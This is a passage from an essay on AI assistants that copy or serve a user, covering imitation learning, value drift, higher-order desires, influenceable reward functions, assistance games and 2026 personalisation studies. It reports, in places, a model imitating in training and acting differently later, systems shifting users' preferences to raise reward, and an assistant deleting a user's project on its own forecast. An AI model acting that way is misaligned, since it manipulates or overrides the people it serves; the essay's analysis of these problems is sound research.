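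Wyeth accepts the argument about the actress but looks for conditions in which it no longer applies. If Mara always did the same thing in the same situation, simulating her once would be enough to predict her, and a cleverer method would have no advantage. But her behaviour varies, so one simulation produces only one of the emails she might write. The training score depends on how probable her actual email was, which depends on all the others she might have written. Brain recordings would narrow the possibilities, which is another reason to include them.

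A predictor can be capable without being dangerous. Cohen and Hutter discuss another argument, from Yudkowsky, that a system able to simulate human planning must contain an ability to plan. They consider whether that part could pursue its own goals, and reply that a planning routine only outputs a plan. If a model works out how Mara would get her deadline extended, the result is just some values in a computer's memory. An assistant would send an email only if its final prediction was that Mara would send one.

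They respond similarly to the idea that part of the model might seize resources to predict better. That part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so there is no reason for it to model them as affecting anything else. They are less sure about whether part of a model could imitate well during training to act differently later. During training, such a part would only approve the imitation, and a constant could do that just as well, so training should tend to gradually remove it. They admit that this depends on how the model is built.

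Yudkowsky's actress analogy applies better to *Guardian Angels* than to Wyeth's proposal, because Branwen would take a large model that already knows more than Mara about most subjects and train it to play her.

### Faster copies, more copies and better copies

A copy that does Mara's work at Mara's pace would be useful, but Branwen hopes for a hundredfold increase in output. An increase that large would change the circumstances in which the copy acts.

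A copy running at 100 times Mara's speed would go through more than eight years of experience in a month. If the editor took a day to answer an email, the copy would wait the equivalent of 100 days, which Mara has never had to do. If it kept learning, it would also change. One commenter on Wyeth's proposal pointed out that people's values shift over ten years, so a fast copy would quickly diverge from its original. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, and the commenter answered that this is mostly because they judge the changes by their new values. Wyeth expects a copy to drift unless it keeps studying the original, and accepts that one running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane.

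Many copies can't rely on asking questions as much as one copy can. Suppose Mara's work involves 500 small decisions a day and a copy asks her about 1% of them, or five. A hundred copies would ask her 500 questions a day, as many as the decisions she used to make herself. To get back to five, they would have to ask about only one decision in 10,000. If one decision in 10,000 caused lasting damage, a single copy would make such a decision about once every 20 working days, and a hundred copies would make five a day. The copies would also share Mara's blind spots, so they would be worse at catching one another's mistakes than a hundred different people would be.

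A faithful copy also might not do the extra work. If Mara gave the copy her manuscript for 16 hours a day, it would go looking for messages to answer, as she does.

Branwen wants the copy's work to be better than the user's own, so that she would recognise it as "what I would have said—but better". Imitation alone doesn't provide this. One simple way to improve on a person is to run the copy five times and do whatever the majority chooses. If the runs are independent, the results are:

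| What Mara does | How often she does it | How often a majority of five copies would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a date wrong | 10% | 0.9% |
| Opens messages first | 60% | 68% |
| Snoozes her alarm | 80% | 94% |

Voting nearly eliminates Mara's occasional slips, but it also reinforces whatever she does more than half the time, so more computing time makes the results worse where she is usually wrong.

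Another way is to reward the copy for better results. In another paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed that this is dangerous even when the system has to stay close to the imitator. The two papers don't conflict. If a model wrongly gives Mara a 1% chance of sending out an unfinished chapter, a pure copy would send one in about 1% of cases, whereas a system rewarded for sending chapters could do it every time. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with the stricter "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under that rule, a system unsure whether Mara would ever send out the chapter doesn't send it.

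## Which of a person's wishes should count when they conflict or change?

A rule against doing anything Mara might not do still leaves an assistant many options, because Mara wants incompatible things. At eleven at night she wants to get up early, and at seven in the morning she wants to stay in bed. Both wishes are hers, and even with perfect information about both, an assistant would have to choose which to act on.

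Readers of *Guardian Angels*, which proposes a model that emulates its user, raised harder cases. One user is addicted to betting on sports, and her assistant could either find her better odds or help her stop. Another wavers over leaving a marriage, and wants help to commit to it in one month and help to get out in another. In a third case, an assistant deletes an unfinished project to free storage space because it predicts that the user will never return to it.

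### Behaviour, statements, desires about desires, and aspirations

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that these are called revealed preferences because choices supposedly reveal them. Mara's morning choices reveal a preference for messages. Her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants, is usually to write.

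In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a distinction that neither of these captures. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read messages. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. According to Pomona College's notes on the essay, Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives an example of a second-order volition that could be Mara's: "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

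Frankfurt compared three kinds of addict. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. A willing addict is delighted to be addicted. A "wanton" addict may also have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which one he acts on. All three take the drug, so logs of their behaviour could be identical. A
log of the user's bets could likewise look the same in all three cases. If she is unwilling, her assistant should help her stop. If she is willing, finding better odds at least serves a wish she endorses. If she is a wanton, she has no second-order volition for the assistant to follow, and it would have to invent one.

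Aspirations are another kind of wish. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes an aspirant as someone trying to acquire a value she doesn't fully have yet. Mara might find revision boring but hope to become a writer who loves it. She can't completely explain why she should enjoy revising, because she would already have to love it to appreciate most of the reasons.

The Pomona notes raise two problems with always favouring the higher-order wish. Second-order desires may not always be what a person really wants, and it is unclear why anyone should stop at the second order. Mara, for example, may have picked up her ideal of the disciplined novelist from a productivity book, and be happier answering her friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered the worry about an endless series of higher orders by appealing to a person's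 "decisive commitments", and later still to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance about them. An assistant that relied on such satisfaction could take a shortcut and persuade Mara to stop minding that she doesn't write, instead of getting her to write.

The case of the deleted project takes less philosophy to resolve. The user hadn't opened the project for a year, but she hadn't deleted it either, and she would probably have asked the assistant to keep it. The assistant confused a forecast of what she would do with a decision about what she wanted. Deleting the project also made the forecast come true, so nobody can find out whether she would have gone back to it. Mara's past behaviour might well support a forecast that she will never finish her book.

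Sorting a user's wishes into kinds doesn't settle which should count when they agree with one another at any one time but change over time. In January, she may want to stay in her marriage, say so, and want that desire to guide her actions. By June, all three may have reversed.

### Lang's Anchoring Problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser is supposed to help a user live better by her own standards, but those standards can change. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever ideals she has now. An adviser that always dropped anchor would keep urging a user to save a marriage she had good reason to leave. One that always chased the horizon would go along with Mara if she decided at ten past seven one morning that she no longer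 believed in early starts.

Lang's adviser builds two models from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of behaviour. One is a digital duplicate of the user as she is, and the other represents the person she wants to be. The adviser gives the reply it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them. In Lang's example, a guest asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. If she is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to be a strict one, the adviser will lean towards suggesting that she decline.

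Suppose the guest replies that this vegetarian ideal isn't hers. The models may have been wrong about her, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still hold the ideal but disown it because it is hard to live up to, or because she doesn't know herself well. Lang worries that akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, can lead people to rewrite the judgement afterwards. If the guest is honest and self-aware, "I never believed that" points to a faulty model and "I no longer believe that" points to a change, but someone making an excuse could say either.

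Callard's account of akrasia explains why careful weighing may not help. Someone choosing between a hike and a concert on their one free day can value both at once, but the considered view of a vegetarian tempted by meat gives its taste no weight at all. Lang would have the adviser support the considered view by default but allow challenges to it. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, so an adviser loyal to Huck's considered view would have told him to turn Jim in.

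Lang proposes that the user and the adviser reason together to tell excuses from real changes. The adviser contributes patterns in the user's behaviour over time, and she contributes what she knows from living her life. The adviser might ask whether she used to hold the ideal, what she felt when it gave its advice, and whether she has met other demands that once seemed too great. Both have to give reasons. The adviser presumes that her values persist unless something has changed, and it asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. She doesn't have to prove that her new values are right, only that she has them. The adviser can't veto her choices, but it can decline to revise its models.

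This is a sensible way to handle Mara's claim, made while she was still in bed, that early rising is overrated. It works less well for the marriage. Lang treats a feeling of self-betrayal as evidence of akrasia, and a feeling of estrangement from an old ideal as evidence of real change, though he accepts that either can mislead. Someone leaving a marriage for good reasons could easily feel both. Lang also says that when the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser should leave its models alone. But an adviser still using models built in January would keep recommending that she stay, so leaving them alone isn't neutral. A user who can't explain herself well would also have more trouble convincing the adviser of a real change than one who argues fluently.

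One objection to Lang's proposal is that a personal adviser would help people with repugnant values, such as a committed eugenicist, to pursue them. Lang replies that developers could exclude values far outside ordinary moral debate, and that self-examination may weaken bad values anyway. The second reply is a hope, since some people become more committed to their views by examining them. Another objection is that users may close themselves off from other opinions. Lang answers that this depends on what they aspire to, since an adviser to someone who wants to be a better father should encourage him to spend time with his family. A further objection is that the advice has no moral authority. Lang replies that it isn't meant to have any, because the adviser only estimates what the user would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be.

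The remaining objection is that the adviser may shape the values it is meant to describe. People tend to trust machines too much, so a user might accept a false description of herself and change to fit it. Lang replies that some influence is unavoidable, that designers can make cautious behaviour the default, and that advertisers and friends already influence people without their consent. These replies are reasonable for an adviser that influences people by accident, but weaker for a system that scores better when its user changes.

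### When changing the user pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

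Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Each function can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different state of mind.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to seeing conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to doing nothing. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his original state. Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

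−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

which is more than 10H whenever H is at least 3. Over five steps, the totals are:

| | Bob's scores as he gives them | Judged throughout by the original Bob | Judged throughout by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Show conspiracy theories | 300 | −500 | 500 |

The system needs no special motive to manipulate Bob, because its actions affect his opinions and changing them raises the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resemble this one, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Standard training on people's ratings is closer to asking Bob after his opinions have changed, since raters judge a response after it may have persuaded them.

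A system that plans only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, because the benefit of converting him would come later than that. But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later harm its influence causes. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but eventually loses the user's trust, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

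| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person at the start | The system locks in early views, and may still change the person to satisfy them |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better, and may still influence them badly |
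| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system often can do nothing |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system serves clickbait and can't plan |
| One version that the designer picks | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

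A system that serves a person's initial wishes gains nothing by altering them, but it can hold the person to those wishes after they change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he then dislikes it, because his earlier self wanted it.

The last objective in the table is the researchers' own. It allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about accepts the result. It would protect the unfinished project if at least one of those versions wants to keep it. In the marriage case, though, helping the person either leave or stay is worse for the version who wants the opposite, so the assistant would probably do nothing. It might also do nothing for the gambler who begs for help, because the version of her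 that is about to place a bet can veto that help.

Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100, but once she has exercised she rates it 100 and wants more. Many people would protect Bob but nudge Diana. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the scores can do both. Mara's change of view between lying under the duvet and sitting at her desk an hour later may present the same problem, and the scores don't show whether she is more like Bob or Diana.

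It doesn't help to object that the original Bob would score conversion far below −100 if it were really so bad, because the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and neither would have any reason to stop. A better objection is that the examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective fails somewhere but don't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also can't directly score the change from one Bob to the other, so it leaves out a wish such as "don't turn me into someone who wants this", which is close to the sort of wish Frankfurt considered essential to being a person. Adding it would improve the description, but a system that can change what Bob wants might also change what he wants to want.

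*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that interacting with a system reveals people's preferences but also partly creates them. A measure of how well a system satisfies people therefore can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

### Choices, reflection and roles

One answer is to do what the user asks now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, a person who claims authority over some part of her life denies that anyone else may control it without her permission. On this view the assistant had no right to delete the project, whether or not the user would have gone back to it. If the person with the troubled marriage asks for a counsellor on Monday and a lawyer on Thursday, the assistant finds both and leaves the decision to her.

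Deference is harder in the case of Alice, who authorised her assistant to refuse her later requests and then withdrew that authority. Respecting her autonomy could mean honouring either instruction. Deference also means helping the unwilling gambler act on a desire she wishes she didn't have. And if an assistant has spent a year shaping someone's choices, deferring to that person partly means following its own influence.

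Another answer is to follow the person's reflective judgement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes autonomy as a capacity to assess one's desires and values critically, whatever their origin. This answer suits the gambler better because it gives weight to her view of her own craving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a version in which the system serves the preferences a person would have if she knew more or thought harder. If Mara opens her messages first only because she wrongly believes her editor expects an answer by nine, her informed preference may be to write first.

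Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. People's preferences also change because they drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to what is available, and in those cases the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones. The person who wants to leave in June may know nothing that she didn't know in January. Also, nobody can observe what Mara would want after ideal reflection, so the system has to use its own forecast, which is another proxy.

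Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shouldn't be the target. An assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, just as a narrower system should meet the standards of its task. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her underlying values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves them room to change but doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

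Developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on ratings. They typically ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, which is a question about standards rather than about what the rater would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without any general theory of whose wishes count.

This approach handles the test cases better than the others, mainly because it tells the assistant how to behave while it is still unsure which wish has authority. A secretary who threw out his employer's half-written novel to save shelf space would be bad at his job, however well he had predicted the employer's habits. In the marriage case, a good secretary would not try to make the decision himself. In the gambling case, he would find out how the gambler regards her betting before looking up any odds.

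Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to allow "normatively acceptable" kinds of change and avoid manipulation, but someone has to decide which kinds are acceptable, and they acknowledge that this isn't easy. They think society should negotiate the standards, which would at least mean the assistant doesn't set them itself. Even agreed standards would leave many everyday choices in Mara's case unsettled. A good assistant might deliver her messages at eight or hold them until noon, depending on what she had asked for, and she may ask for one at night and the other in the morning.

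## How can a system be kept on the user's goals instead of their habits?

If Mara asks at night for quiet mornings but asks for her messages when she wakes up, an assistant could ask her which request she stands by. Her answer would be useful to a system that copies her only if it helped to predict her, and useless to a system that maximises her word count. Asking makes sense only for a system that aims at Mara's goals and is unsure what they are.

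### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described such a system as one of two players in a game, which later researchers call an assistance game. The person knows the numbers θ that define her reward function. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At each step both players see the situation s and act, and both receive the same reward,

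R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ).

The machine therefore has a fixed aim from the start, which is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This differs from adopting her desires as its own. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make some, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, both can benefit when the machine asks questions and the person teaches. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considers only her own two items, her best choice is two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this choice as a direct sign of her preference will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, and the robot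 makes 50 of each, worth 50. The most efficient behaviour is not always the best way to teach the machine, which is a reason to let Mara explain what she wants as well as recording her at work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose Mara's assistant thinks she has one of two goals for her mornings, and it can either hold her messages until noon or deliver them at eight. The table shows what each combination is worth to her:

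| | She wants to write first | She wants to answer messages first |
|---|---|---|
| Hold messages until noon | 10 | 0 |
| Deliver messages at eight | 4 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that she wants to write first. Holding the messages is worth 10p on average, and delivering them is worth 8 − 4p. If the assistant asks and she answers truthfully, it can choose correctly in either case, which is worth 8 + 2p. The gain from asking is therefore the smaller of 6p and 8 − 8p.

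When p is 0.5, the best guess is to deliver the messages, which is worth 6 points. Asking first raises this to 9, so the question is worth asking if the interruption takes 1 point away from her. Asking is not worthwhile when p is below about 0.17 or above 0.875, because the answer is then unlikely to change what the assistant does. If one answer holds for the next 20 mornings, asking is worthwhile at almost any p between 0.01 and 0.99.

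This calculation uses the assistant's estimate of p, so a wrong model of Mara can stop it from asking. Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of people: those who want messages first and open them first on 60% of mornings, and those who want to write first and do so on 60% of mornings. After 100 mornings, 60 of them with messages first, the evidence favours the first kind by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Asking is then worth about 0.002 points, so the assistant never asks.

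If the assistant also allowed for someone who wants to write first but opens her messages on 60% of mornings, the record would fit that person equally well. With equal starting probabilities for all three, p would end up close to 0.5, and the question would again be worth 3 points. So the error model affects both what the assistant infers from behaviour and whether it asks.

### What else can go wrong with the model

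An assistant that infers Mara's goals will sometimes overrule her, which can be a good thing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a simplified game of repeated, independent choices, an ideal robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders.

A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will be too disobedient, and she may be better off with one that simply obeys. Suppose Mara's assistant assumes that she values pages written and messages answered, and nothing else. If she tells it to clear her afternoon for a nap, it will refuse, because a nap can't be the best choice however much she values pages and messages. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend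 erring towards a longer list. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to the person's first order. A robot that uses the reward best fitting her orders should nearly always follow the first one, so if it would refuse, its list is probably missing something.

The assistant also has to judge whether Mara is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If the assistant takes an ordinary morning for a lesson, it may conclude that Mara opened her messages first to show it how mornings should go. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the literal reading, which assumes no teaching, is more robust when the machine may be wrong about whether the person is teaching. But an assistant that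 reads Mara literally can still mistake her habits for her goals.

Early assistance games assumed that the person acted rationally, and they were very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed that assumption and reduced the computation exponentially. The method still relies on the person knowing her own reward function, but Mara may be unsure whether she likes writing in the morning until she has tried it for a few weeks.

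*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like. In its simulations, an assistant that ignored this learning was worse than having no assistant in almost every case. An assistant that allowed for learning generally helped, even when it had the wrong model of how the person learned. In one exception, the simulated person usually chose whatever had gone best so far and occasionally tried something at random. Only an assistant with the correct model of that person helped.

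### Handing over when the models disagree

Another approach asks for help without inferring any goals. It is the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommended for keeping an optimiser close to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, set out the algorithm:

1. List possible models of the person and give each a starting weight.
2. Whenever the person chooses an action herself, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights.
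3. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number the designer picks.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
5. Choose an action with those probabilities. With whatever probability is left over, let the person choose.

Suppose three models of Mara remain when a film producer emails her for the first time:

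| | Reply | Forward to her editor | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model C | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Assistant | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The assistant's probabilities add up to 80%, so it hands the email to Mara 20% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of a handover falls towards zero over time. If w is the starting weight of the correct model, that model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, anything very unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator, although the bound tightens slowly as events get rarer. Their guarantees hold even when a task can't start afresh after a mistake, as with Mara and her editor. Earlier guarantees, including DAgger's, assumed that it could.

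The guarantees require a correct model on the list and an α well below w, whose value nobody knows. The result about unlikely events also requires that the world and Mara respond to an action in the same way whether she or the assistant took it. This condition fails if her editor gets annoyed by automated replies.

The guaranteed limit on handovers is also very loose. For A possible actions, the cubes of the handover probabilities, summed over all time, come to at most

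A(24/w + 12)/α³

on average. With three actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, that is about 7 × 10¹⁹, which promises nothing within Mara's lifetime. The algorithm did far better in a small simulation, in which it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models and ran for 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. On average it handed over about 487 times, or on 4% of those occasions, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

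The imitator still doesn't correct Mara's habits. If the remaining models predict that she opens her messages first on 58%, 60% and 62% of mornings, the assistant opens them on 58%, starts with the book on 38% and lets her choose on 4%. When she chooses, she follows her habit. The models differ only in their predictions of what she would do, so the assistant never has a reason to ask what she wants.

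### Looking for motives

Several systems from 2026 use language models to look for the reasons behind a user's actions. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to learn the subject. An assistant that imitates her will do more of her homework. If the assistant worked out that other commitments were leaving her too little time to study, it could protect time for studying.

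The method starts with plain descriptions of what is on the user's screen. A language model groups descriptions that conflict or form a pattern, proposes a motive for each group, and then groups the motives across days. One observation can support several motives, so taking on administrative work might count as overcommitment in one group and as productive procrastination in another.

Nine people rated the motives inferred about them, along with statements from an earlier system that mostly recorded facts about them. On a scale from −3 to 3, the motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, while the earlier system's statements scored −0.37. The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but the difference was not statistically significant.

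The researchers then built an agent, Dawn, that uses these motives to propose ways of helping. When one user was writing a report, an ordinary agent proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched to social media when she felt uncertain, so it proposed splitting the work into small tasks with scheduled breaks. Twelve other people rated 140 proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary agent's. Both sets averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

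Some of the inferences were wrong in ways that matter for Mara. The system concluded that one participant's evenings cooking with friends were in harmful tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but didn't think this was bad. A system that looks for goals behind habits can therefore infer a problem where the user sees none. Another participant was on spring break during the recording and felt that the system had described only who she was that week.

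Tempo, the system described in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), gives users a larger part in identifying their goals. It groups screen events into actions, actions into activities, and activities into strivings, a psychologist's term for goals a person keeps returning to. Users first answer 12 questions about their roles, stresses and priorities. They can then rewrite, merge or remove what Tempo has inferred, and their corrections constrain its later inferences. When Tempo interpreted one researcher's administrative messages as an effort to build professional connections, the researcher removed that activity, and Tempo moved the messages under research.

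Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They gave 80% of its inferred strivings a positive rating for accuracy, but versions without the opening questions, or without both the questions and the layers, did about as well (79%). The questions made more difference to whether strivings reflected people's priorities, raising the share of positive ratings from 73% to 87%. They could also mislead the system, and one participant had to tell it that they were not becoming a software engineer.

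Tempo's layers made it easier to see where an inference came from. When participants edited strivings, 93% found the layered view transparent enough, compared with 43% for a view that showed only screenshots. But everyone made their corrections in a single session at the end of the week, so the study doesn't show whether those corrections improved later inferences.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of when to offer help. It describes an assistant called Coco that watches the screen and learns from whether the user accepts or dismisses its offers. When Coco summarises what it has learned about the user, its prompt includes the warning "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." That warning is right for Mara's six hours of messages. However, another of Coco's prompts treats repetitive work as possible evidence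 that it should have offered help earlier, and the researchers did not test whether the warning changes what Coco learns.

When ten people used Coco for a week, its score for well-timed offers rose from 0.199 to 0.515 out of 1. In simulations with the same base model, the same way of adapting raised the score from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who liked to hand over work, but left it at 0.39 for a user who preferred to learn. The test for the second user included only ten moments when that user wanted help. Shao and colleagues warn that this kind of adaptation may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

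### Inferring a preference or being told it

A designer could skip much of this inference by asking users for their preferences. Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTARENA*, measured how much difference that makes. They invented ten people with 12 preferences each, such as driving instead of cycling, and had a language model act out each preference on a website. Other models then got 480 tasks that omitted the preferences, such as finding the travel time between two places. The best results came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

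| Information about the user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Preferences inferred from recordings | 15.6% |
| All 12 preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preferences the task requires | 82.9% |

The recordings did contain enough information to identify the preference. Two people who watched 60 of them identified it 86% of the time on average. The system looked at two recordings per task and found a relevant one 72% of the time, but Gemini acted in line with the right preference in only 28% of tasks. Even in those tasks, it succeeded less than half the time, because it clicked the wrong things, repeated the same actions or failed to stop.

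A small model, GPT-5 nano, inferred the preferences, so stronger systems could probably close some of the gap. But the test was easier than real life in one way, because the invented people always acted on their preferences. If one preferred driving, the recording showed driving. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a system could tell Mara's habits from her goals. Supplying preferences directly has a weakness too, since it works only as well as the user's description of herself.

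### Four measures of success

Whether an assistant looks successful depends on what its developers measure. An assistant that copies Mara's habits can do well on each of these measures, and one that follows her goals can do badly:

| Measure | Why a habit-copier may do well | Why a goal-follower may do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Mara repeats her habits | It holds back messages she would have opened |
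| Immediate approval | She likes having her messages ready | She dismisses a reminder to write |
| Later endorsement | She has got used to the arrangement | A useful but difficult week still feels wasted |
| Progress on stated goals | A deadline made her write anyway | She rightly spent the week with a sick friend |

Coco's score is a measure of immediate approval. It counts accepted offers (A), dismissed offers (D) and requests that the user had to make herself (Q), and combines them as

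2A / (2A + D + Q).

If Coco offered to summarise Mara's messages ten times, and she accepted nine offers, dismissed one and requested nothing else, Coco would score 18/19, or about 0.95. The score would be the same whether she wrote a chapter that day or wrote nothing. Shao and colleagues recognise this limit and call for measures of learning, agency and lasting benefit.

In the other studies, the results depended on what was measured. Dawn and the ordinary agent tied on immediate usefulness and differed only when people rated them on underlying needs. Tempo's three versions were equally accurate but differed in how well they reflected people's priorities. However, people gave both sets of ratings within days, and most of Dawn's were for proposals that nobody had carried out. The ratings show that people found the help appealing, which is weaker evidence than if they had endorsed it a month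 later.

Mara's later endorsement seems the best single measure, because her goals are the aims she stands by on reflection. It needs checking against what she got done, since an assistant could also win her endorsement by persuading her to expect less of herself. Progress on her book is easier to check, but the book is only one of the things she cares about.

### Telling a habit-copier from a goal-follower

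When an assistant delivers Mara's messages on an ordinary morning, it might be copying her habit, or it might have inferred that her editor needs an answer. To find out, a tester could change her record and her goal separately and see which one the assistant follows. Running the test on copies of the assistant with edited records would leave Mara unaffected and allow hundreds of trials instead of one a day.

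| Goal given to the assistant | Messages first in the record | Habit-copier opens messages first | Goal-follower opens messages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the book | 30% of mornings | 30% | Rarely |
| Finish the book | 90% of mornings | 90% | Rarely |
| Clear the inbox before going on leave | 30% of mornings | 30% | Usually |
| Clear the inbox before going on leave | 90% of mornings | 90% | Usually |

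A system that imitates the user by always choosing their most likely action would give 0% and 100% instead of 30% and 90%, but it would still be copying their past behaviour.

An assistant could pass the test just by obeying whatever goal it read last. A harder version would leave the goal unstated and change the evidence for it, such as a publishing contract or a calendar entry for the start of Mara's leave. The tester should also allow the assistant to give some weight to the record of Mara's habits. If she opens her messages first on 90% of mornings despite a deadline, that is some evidence that they matter to the book, and a good assistant might check with her.

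Shin and colleagues did something similar when they gave their system the records of a user with contrasting preferences. Gemini's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no records. The drop showed that the system was using information about the particular user, but it didn't show whether the system was following habits or goals.

### The costs of asking

Each question uses some of the user's attention, which the questions are meant to protect. At 1 point each, ten questions a day would cancel out the value of Mara's best morning in the earlier table. Some Tempo users found that its layered view took longer or showed more than they wanted, and Sapkota and colleagues expect that reviewing every inference will become impractical as the record grows. They suggest consulting the user only when her goals conflict or the system's uncertainty is high. That would work for Mara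 if the system's uncertainty estimates were reliable, but the assistant's estimate showed almost no uncertainty when it mistook her habit for her goal.

People also don't always know what they want. One participant could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but added, "I don't really know what the goal is myself". In the earlier example with p = 0.5, if Mara's answer is right with probability a, asking gains 7a − 4 points before subtracting the points lost by interrupting her. The gain is 3 points if she is always right, 1.6 if she is right 80% of the time and 0.9 at 70%, which for a single morning is less than the 1 point lost by interrupting her. Below 57%, the assistant would do better to ignore her answer.

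The same participant wanted Tempo to offer several possible goals to choose from. This would make answering easier but give the system more influence over the answer. Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted flattering descriptions of their goals without checking the evidence. They connect this with the Barnum effect, in which people take vague statements about personality to be uniquely true of themselves. Being watched also changed what people did. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo was learning partly from behaviour that wasn't typical of them.

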